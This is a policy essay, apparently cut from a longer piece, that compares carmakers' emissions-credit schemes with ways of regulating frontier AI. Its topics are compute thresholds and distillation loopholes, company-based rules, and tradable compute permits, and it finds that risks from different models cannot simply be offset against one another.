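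Phasing out a bonus gives firms a reason to sell earlier, as makers of low-speed vehicles did in California. Small annual cuts weaken that incentive. If a credit loses a tenth of its value each year, a maker will bring a sale forward by a year only if doing so costs less than that tenth.

Regulators could also value saved credits at the rate in force when a maker uses them. A low-speed vehicle from 2002 would then have been worth 0.15 credits in 2006 instead of four, and makers would have had little reason to rush. But firms would have less reason to invest early, and they need to know the terms from the start. California refused to devalue credits that makers had already earned.

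### Smooth out the steps and merge the classes

Making an emissions limit rise smoothly with vehicle weight, instead of in steps, removes less of the distortion than one might expect. Suppose the limit loosens by 10 grams every 200 kg, each gram is worth €50 to the maker, and the first extra kilograms cost little to add but later ones cost more, so that a subsidy of €1 per kilogram would make each car 30 kg heavier. If the cars' original weights are spread evenly, the result is as follows.

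| Limit | Cars that gain weight | Average gain over all cars | Average waste per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 10 grams every 200 kg | 87% | 75 kg | €144 |
| Smooth slope of the same steepness | 100% | 75 kg | €94 |
| Flat | None | 0 kg | €0 |

The smooth slope costs less than steps because no maker adds 170 kg to one car to reach an edge, but the fleet becomes just as heavy. Only a flatter slope prevents the added weight. A smooth slope also removes the clusters that let researchers detect added weight in Japan, so a regulator could easily conclude, wrongly, that makers had stopped adding it.

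Merging cars and light trucks into one class would remove a particularly large step in the standard, so firms would no longer have any reason to redesign an SUV to qualify as a truck. Firms that sell many pickups, and their customers, would bear most of the cost.

A merged class still has an outer boundary. California's sales mandate left out most vehicles rated above 8,500 pounds, and a stricter rule below such a line makes it more profitable to build just above it. An exemption may be harder to exploit if it is restricted to its original purpose. In the glider rule, the EPA kept the exemption for nearly new engines, which served that purpose, and limited it for old ones.

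### Let firms trade, but only once the credits are accurate

Credit trading makes a flat standard easier for makers of large cars to meet, which is why a flat standard with trading was the cheapest option in Ito and Sallee's simulation. But trading works only if firms face a real penalty for missing the standard and enough of them have credits to sell. It also spreads any mistake in a credit's value. Tesla could sell the credits it earned for fast refuelling, so overvaluing that feature reduced what other companies had to do. Regulators should correct how credits are valued before they let firms trade them.

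### Count a model's ancestors

AI regulators face a similar choice between correcting what they measure and changing how they use the measurement. *The Limits of Thresholds*, by the AI developer Cohere, warns that developers could game compute thresholds instead of dealing with the risks. For example, a developer could put the computation into a teacher model and release only the student model trained from it.

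The seven principles of Casper and colleagues are meant to close gaps like this. They start from the rule that a developer counts everything it spends on a project, but they allow practical approximations.

Their exemption for resources that others have released for free includes an exception to prevent abuse. Without that exception, a developer could publish its own teacher model and then treat the teacher's compute as free.

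*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, proposes a narrower count. It would include by default all computation that directly contributes to updating a deployed model's parameters, and allow exclusions under clear criteria. New York's legislature tried to cover distilled models by name. But amendments in March 2026 removed that clause, according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Maldonado).

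Casper and colleagues acknowledge that detailed accounting would burden developers and create a security risk. A line-by-line account of how a company built its best model would be valuable to a competitor or a foreign spy.

A wide count would also give developers a new reason to switch, from their own teacher models to a competitor's open one. If a developer trained its own teacher with 3 × 10^25 operations, all of them would count, but none would count if it used a teacher that another company had trained and released. This switch may do little harm if the student is no more capable than a model anyone can already download, but the student might be more capable once the developer has trained it further.

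Deciding which earlier models count as a model's ancestors is also hard. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) imagine a model above the threshold that helps discover a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a new model below the threshold. It is unclear whether the older model's compute should count towards the new one's, and whether the answer changes if people did much of the research. As AI systems do more of their developers' research, more models will have ancestors of this kind.

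### Use compute to decide what to test

Many supporters of compute thresholds want them used only to select models for closer examination. The law-journal article on the role of compute thresholds calls a threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* says it would be better to base thresholds more directly on capabilities, and treats compute as a stand-in until the alternatives mature.

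A filter reduces the gain from staying just below the threshold. Suppose a developer could get below the European threshold by using $1 million less computing, and would also avoid $2 million in compliance costs. If crossing the threshold first triggered a $200,000 test, and the full duties applied only to models that proved dangerous, a developer that expected to pass would avoid only $200,000 by staying below. The incentive the law adds to use less computing would be a tenth as large.

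Erben, Negele and colleagues recommend designing the filter to capture the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If a rule were based directly on rank, developers would have no fixed threshold to stay under. But a developer planning a training run couldn't know how many competitors' models would rank above its own.

Tests alone aren't enough, because nobody can test a model before it exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous traits to appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. They also point out that a developer has a reason not to look for bad test results if those results would bring it under the law. Requiring outside testing of every model above the compute threshold would weaken that incentive, but it wouldn't address dangerous models below the threshold.

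### Let officials reach below the line

The European Commission can classify those models as systemic risks based on criteria such as their capabilities and reach.

This power makes avoidance less profitable even if officials rarely use it. If a developer could save $2 million in compliance costs by staying below the threshold, but thinks it has a 50% chance of being classified anyway, the expected saving is $1 million. Developers have to believe the Commission might use the power, though, and the Commission gave work on its classification criteria low priority for 2026. Officials also have to find out about models that developers had no duty to report.

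The drawback is uncertainty, especially for smaller developers that can't tell whether the law will apply to them. Developers could also find new ways to avoid attention, such as publishing fewer test results or dividing their users among several models so that none has a wide reach.

### Change the threshold by a set procedure

Fixed numbers go out of date. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), which comments on the draft of California's expert report, says that numerical thresholds are particularly at risk of this. Maldonado dates the first model above 10^26 operations, xAI's Grok 3, to February 2025. She cites Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models will exceed that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

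Legislators first have to decide whether a compute threshold is meant to catch models with a given ability or only the leading models. If better algorithms keep halving the compute needed for a given ability every nine months, a threshold meant to catch that ability would have to fall from 10^25 to about 6 × 10^23 in three years. But the law-journal article reports that the compute used for leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year up to 2024. If that growth continued, even at fourfold a year, a threshold meant to catch only the leading models would have to rise to about 6 × 10^26. The two thresholds would be a thousandfold apart, so technical reviewers cannot choose between them until legislators decide the law's purpose.

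*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours raising the threshold over time so that the rules affect only a few systems. Maldonado would have the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

The European Commission can amend its threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, whereas California's law requires only an annual reassessment, as Maldonado notes. But the European threshold still hadn't changed by September 2026, so a procedure for updating a threshold needs a deadline as well as the power to change it.

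Revising the threshold often can disrupt developers' plans, because they schedule large training runs and the data centres for them long in advance. A published formula would make changes more predictable, but it would also let firms time their work around the changes. A developer might delay a run until the threshold rises, or finish one early if it is about to fall. Applying a new threshold only to training runs that begin after a notice period would protect existing plans, but it would also reward developers for starting early.

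### Regulate the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most questions about counting by regulating large developers. Their example law would apply to any firm that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They leave open what the law should require, which could range from publishing information to close supervision like that of nuclear plants.

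Basing the threshold on a developer's annual research spending makes switching much more expensive. A developer slightly above the European compute threshold might get under it by cutting $1 million of computing. With a $1 billion spending threshold, a developer that spends $1.1 billion a year on research would have to cut $100 million of that work. Moving effort from pre-training to reinforcement learning or distillation wouldn't help, because all of it counts as research.

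A company-based rule can also cover risks that no single model creates. One of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples is a developer that has a highly capable agent without secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model with that information. The two could be dangerous together, even though each might be fairly safe alone. Other risks, such as the theft of a valuable algorithm or sabotage by an employee, depend on how the company protects itself.

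A firm could try to avoid the rule by splitting its spending between several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American courts and regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one, for example in bank regulation, and that attempts would be easy to notice in an industry with so few leading developers. Relabelling research is probably a harder problem. A company spending close to $1 billion could describe some of its research as ordinary product engineering, and auditors would have to decide which work counts as research.

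The more serious objection is that a small firm may build something dangerous. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at less than $6 million, which is far below $1 billion even allowing for the research that figure leaves out. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, and that they don't have a very good answer for models behind the leading ones. They think special rules for the largest developers would still be necessary.

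A threshold's effect also depends on what it measures about a company. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*, from the investment firm a16z, argues that revenue separates large firms from small ones better than training cost or compute does, because small teams also build costly models. a16z invests in start-ups that a revenue threshold would exempt. Such a threshold would miss a well-funded laboratory that hadn't started selling anything, which a spending threshold would include.

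Legislators can combine the tests. California applies its strictest duties to firms that pass both a compute and a revenue threshold, which spares small firms but lets a developer avoid those duties by staying below either one. A law that applied to firms passing either a compute or a spending threshold would be harder to avoid, but it would cover more companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a compromise in which training one model above a threshold would bring all of a developer's risky activities under the law.

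### Allowances that AI companies could trade

Tradable allowances would be the most direct way to apply the carmakers' system to AI. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose them for inference but not for training, because they fear that a general cap on computation would harm research. Their main aims are to cut emissions and help small companies and universities compete, not to protect against dangerous models.

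Each year the government would give every large company free allowances for electric power:

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor.

Output is the number of operations the company performs, and the benchmark is the power each operation should need. The assistance factor lets officials favour a company that uses clean energy, for example, or penalise one that broke the rules. Suppose three companies each perform 100 units of computation, the benchmark is one unit of power per unit of computation, and the assistance factor is one. Each company receives 100 allowances. A company that needs 80 units of power can sell 20 allowances, one that needs 100 has none to sell and doesn't have to buy any, and one that needs 125 must buy 25.

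To show that the scheme would reduce computation, Bornstein and Bedi model a company that balances better performance against cost. If x is the number of operations, a the cost of each, and k a measure of how quickly errors fall as x rises, the company maximises

−1/x^k − ax.

The company's best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If each operation also uses up an allowance that the company could have sold at price b, the best choice becomes (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)), which is always smaller. The table shows the results, in arbitrary units, when k is 1 and a and b are both 0.01. A result closer to zero is better for the company.

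| Allowance | Operations used | Trade | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | 10 | None | −0.200 |
| Enough for 10 operations | 7.1 | Sells 2.9 | −0.183 |
| Enough for 5 operations | 7.1 | Buys 2.1 | −0.233 |

The company gains from a generous allowance and loses from a small one, but it performs the same number of operations either way. The reduction in operations comes entirely from the price b, which Bornstein and Bedi assume rather than derive from the number of allowances. Their proof therefore shows that companies compute less when computing costs more, and a tax equal to b would have the same effect.

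The model also fixes each company's allowance in advance, whereas in the proposed scheme the allowance grows with output. If a company exactly at the benchmark performs more operations, it will eventually receive enough extra allowances to cover them. It therefore has a strong reason to use less power per operation, but little reason to perform fewer operations. Bornstein and Bedi criticise credit programmes because total emissions can keep rising under them, but emissions can also keep rising under their own formula. A fleet average for cars has the same problem, because it doesn't limit how many cars a maker can sell.

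Capping only inference would encourage companies to train smaller models for longer, so that each answer takes less computation. That could save energy if enough people use the model. Companies might also relabel some inference as training, for example when they later train on the answers a model gave customers.

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), Larsen and colleagues propose that countries limit the total production of computing capacity and robots, auction tradable permits and pay the revenue to citizens. Selling permits before companies build anything makes evasion harder, at least if governments watch the permitted industrial zones closely. Because the cap applies before anyone decides how to use the chips, moving work from training to inference would not reduce the number of permits a company needs.

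A third proposal, aimed at dangerous models, would cap the total compute for high-stakes training runs. Christoph, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow who studies tradable compute permits, makes the proposal in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an opinion article on the World Economic Forum's website. Developers would need permits for each run, and independent evaluators would set a multiplier that lowers the permit requirement for developers with better safeguards. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the system.

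Christoph points to the European carbon market, where covered emissions have fallen by about 47% since 2005. Some of that fall must have other causes, such as cheaper wind and solar power. He acknowledges that early regulators issued too many permits, that "compute is not harm", and that developers might split their work into runs below the threshold.

His multiplier would work much like the bonus for electric cars. Suppose the cap is 10^27 operations and each run uses 10^26, so ten runs fit. If evaluators count each run at half its compute, 20 runs fit and total compute doubles. This is worthwhile only if the safeguards halve the risk. If they don't, the evaluators' mistake loosens the cap, and developers will put their effort into whatever the evaluators reward.

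### Can a safe model offset a dangerous one?

Carmakers can average their CO2 emissions because a gram does the same damage whichever car it comes from. If one car emits 20 grams less per kilometre and another emits 20 grams more, the two differences cancel out when both cars drive the same distance. For the same reason, buyers and sellers of carbon permits only need to measure the amount of CO2.

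Some AI risks might add up in a similar way. Two models that each have an independent one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster carry almost the same combined risk as one model with a two-in-1,000 chance and another with none. In principle, a company could offset a riskier model with a safer one. But nobody can measure these chances well enough to trade them, so a market would have to trade something else, such as compute.

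Trading compute permits keeps total risk constant only if risk rises in proportion to compute. If ten developers each have one permit and one of them buys the other nine permits to train a single large model, the total compute allowed stays the same, but the large model may pose more or less risk than ten smaller ones would have.

| Use of the ten permits | Total risk if risk is proportional to compute | Total risk if risk rises with the square of compute |
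|---|---|---|
| Ten models with one unit each | 10 | 10 |
| One model with ten units | 10 | 100 |

Nobody knows how a model's risk depends on its size. If the largest models are disproportionately dangerous, which is the premise of rules for the most advanced models, trading permits could increase the risk even if total compute stayed the same, because the developers willing to pay most for permits would probably be those planning the largest models.

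The risks from different models also can't simply be added together. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will use the most helpful model available, however many safer ones are on the market. If one such model is already free to download, keeping a second one off the market may achieve little. In Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of the agent and the biology model, the danger comes from combining the two, so adding their separate scores would leave it out.

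Car safety is a better comparison than carbon for risks like these. A maker can't sell a car with faulty brakes even if the rest of its fleet brakes well. The same applies to many smaller harms from AI, because a fair hiring tool at one company doesn't help an applicant rejected by a biased one at another.

The comparison with carmakers' credits works well for the electricity AI uses and the emissions it causes, which is where Bornstein and Bedi apply it. It could also work for a limit on total computing capacity, if the aim were to slow the whole industry. For catastrophic risks, each model or developer would first have to meet a minimum standard, and buying permits would not exempt it. Beyond that minimum, governments could still let developers trade permits for compute.

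Christoph's comparison with banks has the same limit. Regulators make banks hold more capital against riskier loans, and that capital absorbs the losses if borrowers default. A compute permit makes a risky training run more expensive but provides nothing to absorb the harm if the model causes a disaster.
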